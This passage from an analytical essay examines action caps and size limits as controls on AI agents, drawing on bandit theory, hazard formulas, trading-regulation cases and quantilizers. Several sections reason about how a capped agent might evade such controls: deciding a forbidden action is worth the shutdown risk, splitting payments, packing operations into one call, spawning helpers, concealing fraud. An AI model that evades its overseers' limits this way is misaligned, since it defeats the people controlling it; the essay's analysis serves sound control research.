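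A large enough store removes both the boldness and the extra caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, however many steps the agent plans for, it then picks the action with the highest average reward. A store is large enough if it is at least the number of steps left multiplied by the largest possible gain or loss per step. An agent with ten steps left that can gain or lose at most $100 on each needs no more than $1,000.

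Penalties work badly on an agent whose store is nearly empty. The assistant with ten points of patience left treats a loss of 100 points the same as a loss of 1,000, so a heavier penalty for infuriating the user doesn't change its choice. The researchers suggest rewarding safer outcomes instead. Even this can guarantee that the agent avoids a bad outcome only if some available action has no chance of causing it.

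They also ran an informal test of the coin game on five language models and warned that the results had no statistical weight. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose the silver coin first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without this kind of reasoning also chose silver. In this small sample, more thinking led to bolder choices, as critics would expect of an agent that has few actions and unlimited time to think about them. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and a puzzle with stated odds is very different from office work.

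An action cap shortens the agent's horizon but doesn't create a store that can run out. If nothing can stop the agent before it reaches the cap, it has no reason in this model to become bolder. The danger arises when the company depends on another threat, such as switching off any agent it catches breaking the rules.

Suppose a forbidden action would gain the agent 20 points, which it keeps even if the company catches it. It has a 50 percent chance of being caught, which would cost it all its later actions, each worth one point. With 199 actions left after the forbidden one, it would lose an average of 99.5 points and should hold back, but with nine left, it would lose an average of only 4.5 and should go ahead.

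A daily limit doesn't weaken the threat of shutdown in the same way. An agent with ten actions a day for a year has about 3,650 actions to lose, if it values being able to act in the future. A company that relies on this threat therefore has a reason to prefer a daily limit to a small budget for a single task.

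## The case that a cap still limits learning and correction

An agent limited to ten actions can pick the best ten only if it knows beforehand what each one will do. Defenders of caps reply that an agent learns much of this by acting. A cap therefore gives it fewer trials to find out what works, fewer attempts at anything that may fail, and fewer chances to correct a result that starts to go wrong. Each of these limits can matter on its own. For example, an agent that knows which email to send may still have to send it to several people before one agrees. Even if its first email wins a customer, it may have to answer complaints for years to keep that customer.

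The longest arguments that plans fail without experiment are about how far any AI could plan ahead, not about caps. Their writers usually wanted to know whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The arguments are relevant to caps because an agent that can rarely experiment has to rely more on its plans.

### Why advance plans go wrong

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no intelligence, however great, could reliably make certain predictions, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems. No measurement is exact, so some error is always present and soon makes the forecast unreliable. After about ten days, for example, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same place.

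Pinball is chaotic too. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* quotes an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. A player who knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre would be uncertain by half a millimetre after one bounce and by more than six centimetres after four. A measurement 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. A more intelligent player would face the same limit, because predicting each further bounce requires another fivefold improvement in precision.

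AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page by the same two researchers, extends the argument to people. Groups of brain cells sometimes behave chaotically, and where they do, even a perfect simulation of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Heninger and Johnson concede that much human behaviour is still predictable, at least statistically. An agent might know that 70 percent of managers approve a certain kind of request without knowing whether a particular manager will. Knowing the odds is enough if the agent can ask several managers, but if it has to rely on a single email, it risks a refusal it could not predict.

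The same page nearly makes the case for frequent action. People can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew. The page describes pinball as "more about reacting to new information than about planning your future moves".

A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected on the online forum LessWrong that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. The office agent can't know which supplier will reply today, but it can pay a bill that is due regardless of the replies. A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that a player can steer the ball away from the places where small differences matter most without predicting its whole path. This works only if the player can watch the ball and act at the right moment. A capped agent might manage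 it with unlimited observation and one well-timed push, but not with a plan made in advance.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes the broader objection that the argument would also rule out things humans already do. Humans can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they run farms, airlines and governments. That fairly answers anyone who thinks chaos makes planning useless, but it helps the defenders of caps, because a farmer copes with unpredictable weather by irrigating when it's dry and harvesting early when a storm is coming, and a strict cap would take away some of those responses.

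Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew a similar conclusion about long-term strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI may far surpass humans at processing information, but they expect this advantage to shrink as plans reach further into the future. Skill helps in forecasting next week, but at some longer range a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb.

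Barak and Edelman infer that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with longer horizons, partly from Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. AI Impacts replies that a chief executive may also need charisma, so companies may accept a lower score to get it. It adds that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. A reader of the original essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that most would fail isn't enough.

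A cap doesn't necessarily force an agent to predict far ahead, because the agent can take its actions close together. If it spreads ten actions over a year, it must predict about five weeks at a time, but if it takes them all in one afternoon, it only has to predict a short way ahead, where skill helps most.

Limited computing power is another source of error. A courier could visit 66 suppliers in about 5 × 10^92 different orders, too many for any computer to compare. Approximate methods often still find a good route. But when a planner has to approximate the behaviour of a market or a group of people, it may not discover how wrong its approximation was until it acts.

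### Finding out which actions work

Mathematicians use a problem called the "multi-armed bandit" to study how much trial and error is needed. It is named after a row of slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The player can learn about a machine only by playing it, and each result is noisy. Suppose the player has *n* machines, wants one whose average payout is within ε of the best, and accepts a probability δ of getting this wrong.

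Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that any method needs, in the worst case, an expected number of trials that grows in proportion to:

(*n*/ε²) × log(1/δ)

An earlier method needs at most a constant multiple of this number of trials, so the bound can be improved only by a constant factor. The gap is squared because the player needs four times as many results to halve the error in an average.

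Suppose the office agent has ten wordings for a payment reminder and must find one whose reply rate is within ten percentage points of the best. Then *n*/ε² is 10/0.01, or 1,000. The agent could send 1,000 reminders in five days with 200 actions a day, but would need 100 days with ten. To get within one percentage point of the best, it would need to send a hundred times as many. These figures leave out the constant and the logarithm, and the theory is much better for showing how the number of reminders needed grows than for calculating it exactly. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) reports a related lower bound that divides *n*/ε² by 18,375.

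Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest gap an agent can reliably detect in *N* trials, which is roughly √(*n*/*N*). With two wordings and 200 emails, that gap is ten percentage points. With ten emails, a twentieth as many, it is about 45 points, or 4.5 times as large. The agent could still tell a reply rate of 70 percent from one of 25 percent, and many useful differences are that large.

A more detailed version of the bound helps the case of the critics of caps. *Open Problem (2016)* gives it as a sum with one term, 1/Δ², for each inferior option, where Δ is the gap between that option and the best. If two options fall short by 0.5 and a third by 0.05, the terms are 4, 4 and 400. Nearly all the trials are needed to distinguish the best option from the close second, and an agent that would accept either can skip them. So if actions differ greatly in their effects, as critics believe,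 a few trials may be enough to find a good one.

That reasoning fails when a powerful action works only rarely. If a trick gets past a security check once in 1,000 tries, an agent that tries it ten times has a 99 percent chance of failing every time. It then could not tell the trick from one that never works. Trials can also expose an agent that is acting covertly. If people have a 2 percent chance of noticing each trial, they have a 64 percent chance of noticing at least one in 50.

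Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the need for real trials will slow AI down generally, though they don't discuss caps. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could add. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy.

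*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects the idea of strict speed limits on AI progress. Its disagreement with those who defend such limits is mainly about how much of the world resembles chess. Barak and Edelman identify one difference that matters for any agent: a chess program can try a move, see what follows and return to the same position, but someone who has sent an email can't go back to the moment before.

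An agent can also learn without using counted actions. If the company has already sent 50,000 reminders, the office agent can compare their reply rates in the company's records, and a single search might give it more evidence than sending 1,000 new emails. Here too, it matters whether the cap counts reading as an action.

But records have gaps. If the company sent its polite reminder only to loyal customers, the high reply rate may reflect their loyalty rather than the wording. Records also contain little about actions nobody has taken. A simulation can fill some of these gaps, but it depends on what its builder knew about the customers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so an agent can't get it by reading.

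An agent could also run many trials through one counted action, such as running a program that emails 1,000 customers and compares ten wordings. The agent would get the data, but unless the program adjusted itself along the way, every email would go out before the agent could learn from the first reply. This matters little for reminders, but with break-in attempts, the first failure might alert people who could stop the rest.

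### Having more than one attempt

Even an agent that knows the right action may need to repeat it. If 70 percent of managers would approve a request and their decisions are independent, asking three managers instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one approval from 70 to 97 percent.

Retries matter even more in a job with several steps. Suppose a job takes ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working, and the agent can see at once whether a step has failed. With exactly ten actions, it finishes only if every step works the first time, which happens 60 percent of the time. With one spare action it finishes 90 percent of the time, and with two, 98 percent. A cap that removes just one or two spare actions can therefore make the agent much less likely to finish. But a capable agent needs only a few spare actions, as long as its failures are visible and do no lasting harm.

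More attempts also mean more chances of doing something forbidden. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for this. It treats a run as up to *K* attempts at a job. The run ends early if the agent finishes, if it stops safely or asks for help, if a monitor shuts it down, or if one of its actions has an effect outside the bounds its operator set.

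Let *e* be the chance, at each attempt, that the run ends with an out-of-bounds effect, and *h* the chance that it ends for any reason. The agent reaches attempt *t* with probability (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). Multiplying this by *e* and adding up the first *K* attempts gives the chance of an out-of-bounds effect during the run:

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

The table applies the formula to a cut from 100 attempts to ten.

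| Case | *e* | *h* | Attempts | Chance of an out-of-bounds effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cap | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 20% |
| Tight cap, same behaviour | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 8% |
| Tight cap, riskier attempts | 0.03 | 0.07 | 10 | 22% |

In the last row, the agent responds to the cap by choosing attempts that are three times as likely to end out of bounds. Those extra endings also raise *h* from 0.05 to 0.07. The chance is slightly higher than under the loose cap. The tight cap reduces the chance only if it makes each attempt less than about 2.7 times as dangerous.

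Much of the dispute about caps is over which of the last two rows describes a real agent. Defenders have in mind an agent that behaves as it would without a cap until it runs out of attempts, while critics have in mind one that knows it has only ten attempts and uses them differently. The formula doesn't show which is right, because *e* is one of its inputs.

Bouke splits *e* into two factors: the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds, and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. A tight cap could raise either factor, since the agent might break the rules more often or pick a less protected target. Better permissions and isolation reduce the second factor without changing the number of attempts. A monitor can also help. If it ended another 5 percent of runs at each attempt, the loose-cap figure would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent.

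A tight cap means the agent finishes fewer jobs, even if its behaviour doesn't change. Suppose each attempt has a 0.05 chance of ending the run, of which 0.03 comes from finishing the job. Lowering the cap from 100 attempts to ten reduces the agent's chance of finishing from about 60 percent to about 24 percent. That is a 60 percent reduction, and out-of-bounds effects fall by the same proportion. If a manager then restarts every unfinished run and the agent picks up where it left off, both finished jobs and out-of-bounds effects rise again.

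Dividing the attempts among copies is riskier than leaving them with one agent. If ten agents work independently with ten attempts each, the chance that at least one goes out of bounds is 1 − (1 − 0.08)^10, or about 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for one agent with 100 attempts. The risk is higher because ten agents have to stop separately, whereas one agent stops for good when it finishes or gives up. Bouke cautions that agents which share a model or a task may not behave independently. If they don't, the chance could be anywhere from 8 to 80 percent.

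He also warns against applying an estimate from one budget to another. If an agent's behaviour depends on how many attempts remain, *e* and *h* may change with the budget. A company that has watched its agent make 100 attempts at a time can't rely on the result of setting *K* to 10. It has to test the agent under the cap it plans to use, and Bouke recommends that testers report whether the agent knew its limit.

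*F*(*K*) measures only how likely an out-of-bounds effect is, and treats a small leak and a ruined company alike.

### Correcting drift

Some goals require further action even after an action succeeds. A company that balances its accounts today will have to balance them again next month, because customers keep paying late and prices keep changing. How much a cap matters for such a goal depends on what happens when errors go uncorrected.

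Let *x*(*t*) be the distance of some quantity from its target at time *t*, and suppose that it changes as follows:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + noise

The noise has an average of zero and a variance of 1. Every *k* steps, the agent acts and resets *x* to zero. Just before a reset, the variance of *x* is (*a*^(2*k*) − 1)/(*a*² − 1), or *k* if *a* is 1. The table compares correcting every 10 steps with correcting every 50.

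| What an uncorrected error does | *a* | Variance after 10 steps | Variance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10 percent a step | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Stays the same size | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Grows by 10 percent a step | 1.1 | 27 | about 65,600 |

Acting a fifth as often makes almost no difference in the first row. That row might describe a meeting room that people tidy whether or not the agent reminds them. In the middle row, the variance grows fivefold, so the typical error (its square root) a little more than doubles. The office agent's bank balance behaves this way.

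In the last row, the typical error rises from about 5 to about 256. Errors of this sort compound. For example, an unanswered complaint leads to an angry review, which produces more complaints, and a missed payment leads to a penalty that makes the next payment harder to meet. If the agent waits too long, it may also need a much larger correction than any single action can make.

Even much better forecasting would add little to the time the agent could wait. If it could predict 99 percent of the noise variance and allow for it in advance, it could wait 33 steps, instead of ten, before the variance reached 27. Predicting 99.99 percent would extend the wait to 57 steps. Each hundredfold improvement adds about 24 steps, as we would expect from Heninger and Johnson's argument about chaos.

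Under a rate limit, the agent can keep making corrections for as long as it runs. With a total budget of ten corrections, used once every ten steps, it could contain a self-amplifying error for 100 steps but could not correct it after that.

Control theorists also ask how much information an agent needs to keep a growing error within limits. Suppose the agent knows *x* only to within some interval. Each step multiplies the width of the interval by *a*, and each bit of new information can halve it. If the agent uses *R* bits per step, its uncertainty stays within limits only if 2^*R* outpaces *a*:

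*R* > log₂ *a*

This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. When *a* is 1.1, the requirement is only about 0.14 bits per step, or one bit every seven steps. An agent that acts once every 50 steps would need about seven bits per action, enough to choose among 118 corrections. A single payment carries more than that, because its amount can take thousands of values.

Critics can fairly take this as support, since a few precise actions can carry all the information needed to stop an error from growing without limit. But a bounded error can still be enormous, because noise keeps arriving between actions, and even a very detailed action can't correct for noise that comes after it.

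### People who respond

Unlike drift, people react to what the agent does. Competitors change their prices, banks freeze accounts, and a supplier who feels cheated calls a lawyer. Barak and Edelman cite such interactions among large numbers of people as one reason long-range strategies become unpredictable. They add that humans would have AI tools of their own, so an agent's opponents would improve as it did.

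Planning actions in advance is especially hard in markets, because traders look for patterns and trade on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. AI Impacts therefore describes markets as probably "anti-inductive", meaning that a past pattern becomes less reliable as people learn about it. An agent that fixed its trades in advance from last year's prices would be relying on patterns that its rivals' trades were removing.

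A cap puts an agent at a disadvantage against opponents who can act more often. Suppose the office agent is competing for an order against a rival who can change its offer every half hour, or 16 times in an eight-hour day. If the agent has ten actions a day and needs six for other work, it can answer only four of those changes, and the rival's later offers may go unanswered until the next day. Similarly, an agent attacking a computer system may spend eight actions finding a password, only to have an administrator change it.

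The agent can make up for some of this with conditional instructions. For example, it might email the customer an offer to beat any competing price by 2 percent, down to a fixed minimum. That one email covers every price the rival might quote. In a computer attack, the agent could similarly use a program that monitors an account and responds to changes.

Such instructions cover only the responses the agent anticipated. If an opponent can respond in two ways at each of ten stages, there are 1,024 possible sequences, though one simple rule can often handle many of them. A rule about price can't handle a rival who wins the order by offering something else, such as faster delivery. An opponent who understands the rule can also exploit it. For example, a rival could quote a price low enough to push the agent's offer down to its minimum, then let the agent win an unprofitable order.

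### Goals that one step can finish

A cap restricts an agent most when its goal requires repeated adjustment. Keeping a company solvent, holding a customer's trust and running a research programme all require the agent to correct errors as they accumulate and adapt to how people respond. So does hiding a long-running fraud, since the agent must keep answering auditors and explaining missing money. Ten actions might be enough to start any of these, but they wouldn't sustain it for long.

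A cap restricts an agent least when one irreversible action finishes the job. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's records or publishes a trade secret has nothing left to correct, and its opponents can't undo the result however quickly they respond. In Bouke's formula, *F*(1) equals *e*, so even a cap of one attempt leaves the full risk of the first attempt. The agent may still need to prepare, and if it has misjudged the action, it may fail and reveal itself. But if it already has access and knows what the action will do, having few actions left afterward doesn't hinder it.

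Many goals fall between these extremes. For example, a bank might be able to recall a transfer for only 24 hours. If nobody notices the transfer in that time, the agent succeeds without taking any further action, so a cap on its actions matters much less than how often someone checks the account.

An agent can also use a single action to pursue a goal that needs ongoing adjustments, by hiring a manager or starting a program to make them, unless the cap counts its helpers' actions.

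A low cap hinders most of the office agent's honest work for its company, because that work needs follow-up, while several of the worst mistakes the agent could make take only one step. A strict cap can also prevent the agent from repairing such a mistake. If the cap is ten actions a day and the tenth pays the wrong supplier, the agent can't ask the bank to stop the payment. The company could avoid this by exempting a few actions from the cap, such as cancelling a payment or alerting a manager, provided that the agent can't use them for anything else.

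## The case for limiting the size of actions as well as their number

The office agent's company could also limit how much the agent may pay at a time. If it allows ten payments a day of up to $500 each, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 in a day, whether it malfunctions or chooses its payments with great skill. In general, if the effects of actions add together and no action has an effect larger than *m*, then *n* actions have a total effect of at most:

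*n* × *m*

This holds for any agent, so the company doesn't have to predict how its agent will respond to the limits. But the company has to set both limits. If it allows ten payments of any size, *m* can be as large as the bank balance, and if it only limits each payment to $500, the agent can still make a thousand payments.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

An action cap gives an agent a reason to combine small payments into large ones, and a size limit gives it a reason to split large ones. With a limit of $500 per payment, it could still send $3,300 to the wrong supplier in seven payments. A cap of ten actions a day wouldn't prevent that, but it would leave the agent only three more actions that day.

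People split transactions for ordinary reasons too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a British bank regulator's decision to fine the London arm of Citigroup, describes a case from May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company into its Citigroup account, which required the bank to buy and sell the shares simultaneously. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order, so Citigroup's staff sent it again as two smaller orders.

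Only the first of these arrived before the exchange's closing auction ended. Staff also hadn't noticed that the exchange had rejected the matching sale. Citigroup therefore bought two million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit didn't restrict how much Citigroup could trade in total, and splitting the order created a new risk that only some of the pieces would go through. Citigroup later concluded that its software should have been able to split such orders automatically.

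Size limits work best where a few actions account for most of the effect, which is where caps on the number of actions work worst. Suppose the office agent's 66 daily bills average $150 and follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.16. Only about 2.5 percent of the bills exceed $500, but they make up 60 percent of the money. A manager who approved just those bills would check most of the company's spending by looking at one or two a day.

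The size limit also reduces what the agent can gain by choosing carefully. The bills below $500 average about $61, so even ten payments of the full $500 would total only about eight times as much as ten of those bills picked at random.

The company could get the same guarantee, with more flexibility, by limiting the daily total to $5,000, which would permit one payment of $3,300 or fifty of $100. However, a limit on the total depends on a correct running count of the agent's spending. Separate limits on size and number still work if that count fails, and they can catch some faults earlier. A size limit rejects a mistyped payment of $4,000 that would fit within the total, and an action cap stops a loop of $1 payments long before it reaches $5,000.

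### What regulators require of automated traders

Trading software can make a very large trade or a very large number of small ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to limit both. They must block orders with an unusually large value or number of shares, and limit how many messages they send to submit, change or cancel orders.

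Another control, the execution throttle, counts how many times the firm has applied a trading strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This resembles Osogami's proposal that an agent stop after a fixed number of actions and consult a human, although the throttle counts repetitions of a single strategy.

RTS 6 also requires limits on the firm's overall financial risk, and the firm must count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. Before using a new algorithm, the firm must limit the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many markets and financial products it can trade. Staff can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the firm's risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised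 it.

The American rule puts more weight on the total. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't explicitly require a limit on the number of messages, though a check for duplicates should stop some runaway loops. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer.

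Neither text gives figures for these limits, so each firm has to choose its own. A firm can therefore have every type of control on the list and still set one of them too high to be useful.

### Two trading errors

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost over $460 million after its software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the software was supposed to divide each customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had traded enough shares. But a technician had failed to copy new code onto one of eight servers, and that server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the function that kept the old program's running total and never retested the program.

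When 212 small customer orders reached that server, it kept trading without accounting for what it had already bought or sold. It completed more than four million trades in 397 million shares. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of them through. If Knight had allowed at most 1,000 trades per customer order, which should be more than enough for a small one, the server could have made no more than 212,000 trades, about 5 percent of the actual number. If losses had fallen in proportion, Knight would have lost around $24 million.

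Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read messages of that type. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused more orders to set off the old program. Slowing the trades would have given staff more time, but an automatic stop wouldn't have depended on staff finding the cause under pressure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

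Citigroup's error ten years later began with one very large instruction. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million worth of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

Citigroup limited each order in a basket to $2 billion and 200 million shares. These limits stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, but the other 291, worth $196 billion in total, were each small enough to pass. Citigroup had no firm limit on the value of the whole basket. The $2 billion limit would have allowed 349 orders worth up to $698 billion in total, more than the $444 billion in the mistaken basket.

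The software did show an overridable warning about the total, but the warning didn't display the amount because market data was missing. It was one of 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader dismissed them without scrolling down.

A second system then rejected seven orders and began to sell the remaining $189 billion gradually over the rest of the day. Its controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, most of them because of limits on the rate of messages. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything about 14 minutes after placing the orders. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 percent of what the second system had accepted, and the incident cost the bank $48 million. The gradual schedule worked like a rate limit because it left time for a person to notice the mistake.

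A cap on the number of instructions from the trader would not have prevented this error, because the trader gave only one. Counting became useful only after software had turned that instruction into many messages. The FCA concluded that a firm limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Within two weeks, the London firm introduced a basket limit of $4 billion and reduced its limit per order to $250 million. The lower limit per order alone would still have allowed a basket of 349 orders to reach $87 billion.

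Both firms lacked an automatic block on the total. Nobody was trying to get around a limit in either error, so the cases are better evidence about malfunctions and typing mistakes than about an agent that plans how to evade its controls.

### When effects don't add up

The limit of *n* × *m* applies to the quantity the company measures, but the harm may grow faster than that quantity. Knight's trades, for example, moved the prices at which it was trading. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10 percent.

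Suppose each share that a firm buys raises the price of the next one by *k* dollars. Compared with the starting price, a firm that buys *N* shares overpays by about:

*kN*²/2

If the firm makes twice as many trades of the same size, it overpays four times as much. Limits on the size and number of trades still limit the loss, but the firm has to calculate that loss using the total amount traded. RTS 6 allows for this by requiring firms to adjust their risk limits as the effect of their orders on the market changes.

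Some effects multiply. If each action can at most double the number of people who have seen a confidential document, ten actions can multiply the audience by at most 1,024, and five by at most 32. More generally, if no action multiplies the effect by more than *m*, then *n* actions can multiply it by at most *m*^*n*. A cap on the number of actions is more powerful in this case than when effects add, because halving the number cuts the maximum by much more than half.

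A small action can also have much larger consequences. If the company has just enough money for wages, a mistaken payment of $500 could leave it unable to pay its staff, some of whom might quit. The size limit caps the payment but not the harm, which depends on how close the company was to running out of money.

Many actions have no natural measure of size. The company can restrict an email to five recipients or 50 rows of customer data, which would prevent the agent from sending the whole customer list to a stranger at once. But one sentence to one person could reveal a trade secret or insult the company's largest customer, and no limit on length or recipients would prevent that.

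### Measuring effects without money

Researchers have tried to define an action's effect in ways that don't depend on money. These definitions are called impact measures. One of them, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Deleting the only copy of a file would therefore bring a larger penalty than moving the file to another folder.

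Attainable utility preservation measures an action's effect using goals instead of situations. The developer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. If one of these goals were to pay next month's wages, emptying the bank account would bring a large penalty. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring access it doesn't need.

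Osogami objects that these methods require observing the state of the world, which restricts them to relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, where an agent moves around a small board. He notes that researchers have done little work on impact measures for agents that see only part of their surroundings. He considers the research important but wants additional safeguards, such as a limit on actions, that require less knowledge of the surroundings.

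His objection is strongest for the global catastrophes that concern him, since nobody knows which signs to look for. A company worried about smaller harms can observe its own files, accounts and permissions, so it could penalise an agent for destroying records even if it couldn't measure the loss of a customer's trust. But a penalty is weaker than a fixed limit, because an agent that weighs the penalty against its reward will accept a large effect if the reward is large enough.

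### Limiting how selectively an agent chooses

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method that doesn't require measuring effects. It limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour, such as the emails that the company's staff would normally write. Taylor's agent, which she called a quantilizer, ranks the ordinary options by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, whereas most planning programs look for the option with the highest score. Options more common in ordinary behaviour are more likely to be picked.

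Suppose an ordinary employee would send a particular email with probability *p*. If the email is outside the top fraction, the quantilizer never sends it. If it is inside, the quantilizer sends it with probability *p*/*q*, because it has spread all of its choices over a fraction *q* of the original options. No email can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. It follows that for any kind of harm:

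expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

If one ordinary email in a million causes a disaster and *q* is 0.1, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's emails will cause one. This is true even if nobody can tell which emails are disastrous. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring email will send a disastrous one every time if that happens to be the email with the highest score.

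A developer can get a similar guarantee by having a model write *k* drafts independently and sending the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular email appears among the drafts is at most *k* times its chance of being written in a single draft, so choosing the best of ten drafts makes no email more than ten times as likely. The guarantee is relative to the model's usual drafts, which may be riskier than what an employee would write.

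The number of actions matters when the agent makes several choices in a row. Each choice can make its outcome up to 1/*q* times as likely as it would be in ordinary behaviour, so a sequence of *n* choices can become up to (1/*q*)^*n* times as likely. Expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. When *q* is 0.1, the factor is 10 for one action, 1,000 for three and ten billion for ten.

The increase can be that large. Suppose a disaster happens only if three choices in a row all come from the 10 percent of options that score highest. An employee who ignored the scores would cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts, but the quantilizer would cause it every time. Osogami describes this kind of danger, in which acceptable actions form an unacceptable sequence. But if harms simply add together and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the factor for the total harm stays at 1/*q*, however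 many actions the agent takes.

A developer can keep the overall factor at ten by setting *q* to 0.1^(1/*n*), which makes the agent less selective at each step as the number of steps *n* grows.

| Actions | Share of ordinary options kept at each step | Share the agent may reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% |
| 10 | 79% | 21% |
| 200 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

With 200 actions, the agent can avoid only the worst 1 percent of options at each step, so it behaves almost like an ordinary employee. With ten, it can avoid the worst fifth. An action cap therefore complements a limit on selectivity, because an agent that takes fewer actions can choose each one more carefully without weakening the guarantee. An action cap alone gives no such guarantee, since an agent free to search for the best option could make a very rare and harmful action certain on its first try.

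The agent could also apply the method once to a whole day's work, by choosing among complete plans that an employee might ordinarily follow. The factor would stay at 1/*q* however many actions the plan contained. But the agent would have to decide in advance how to respond to anything that might happen that day. The developer would also need a good description of how employees behave over whole days, which is much harder to get than examples of single emails.

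Every version of this method depends on ordinary behaviour being reasonably safe. If one ordinary sequence in 1,000 ends in disaster, a factor of 1,000 allows the agent to cause a disaster every time. The method also limits useful behaviour as strictly as it limits harm. If only one ordinary email in 1,000 would persuade a difficult customer to pay, a quantilizer with *q* set to 0.1 will send such an email at most 1 percent of the time. A company that wants its agent to find solutions its staff would almost never think of has to use a smaller *q*, which weakens the guarantee.

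## How much one counted action can do

Any cap on an agent's actions depends on how much a single counted action can contain. Osogami's argument for caps needs single actions to be small, while critics expect a capable agent to find a large one. The leverage of a counted action is roughly:

operations it sets off × average effect of each operation

An agent can raise the first factor by packing many operations into one call. The second depends largely on what the agent's accounts and passwords let it do.

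### Packing many operations into one call

Developers encourage packing several operations into one action because it makes agents cheaper and faster. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes programmatic tool calling, which lets a model write a short program that uses its tools, instead of requesting each call separately.

In Anthropic's example, someone asks which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budgets. A model that calls its tools directly requests each person's expenses, reads more than 2,000 items and adds them up itself. If the model can instead write a program that calls the tools, the program fetches all the expenses in parallel, compares each total with that person's limit and returns the two or three names that are over. The model then reads about 1 KB of results instead of 200 KB.

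According to Anthropic, a program that makes 20 tool calls saves at least 19 passes through the model. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. Anthropic's *编程式工具调用*, from the Chinese edition of its current documentation, reports an average gain of 11 percent on two tests of web research, with 24 percent fewer input tokens. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implementing programmatic tool calling on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains how to use the same technique on Amazon's service for running AI models.

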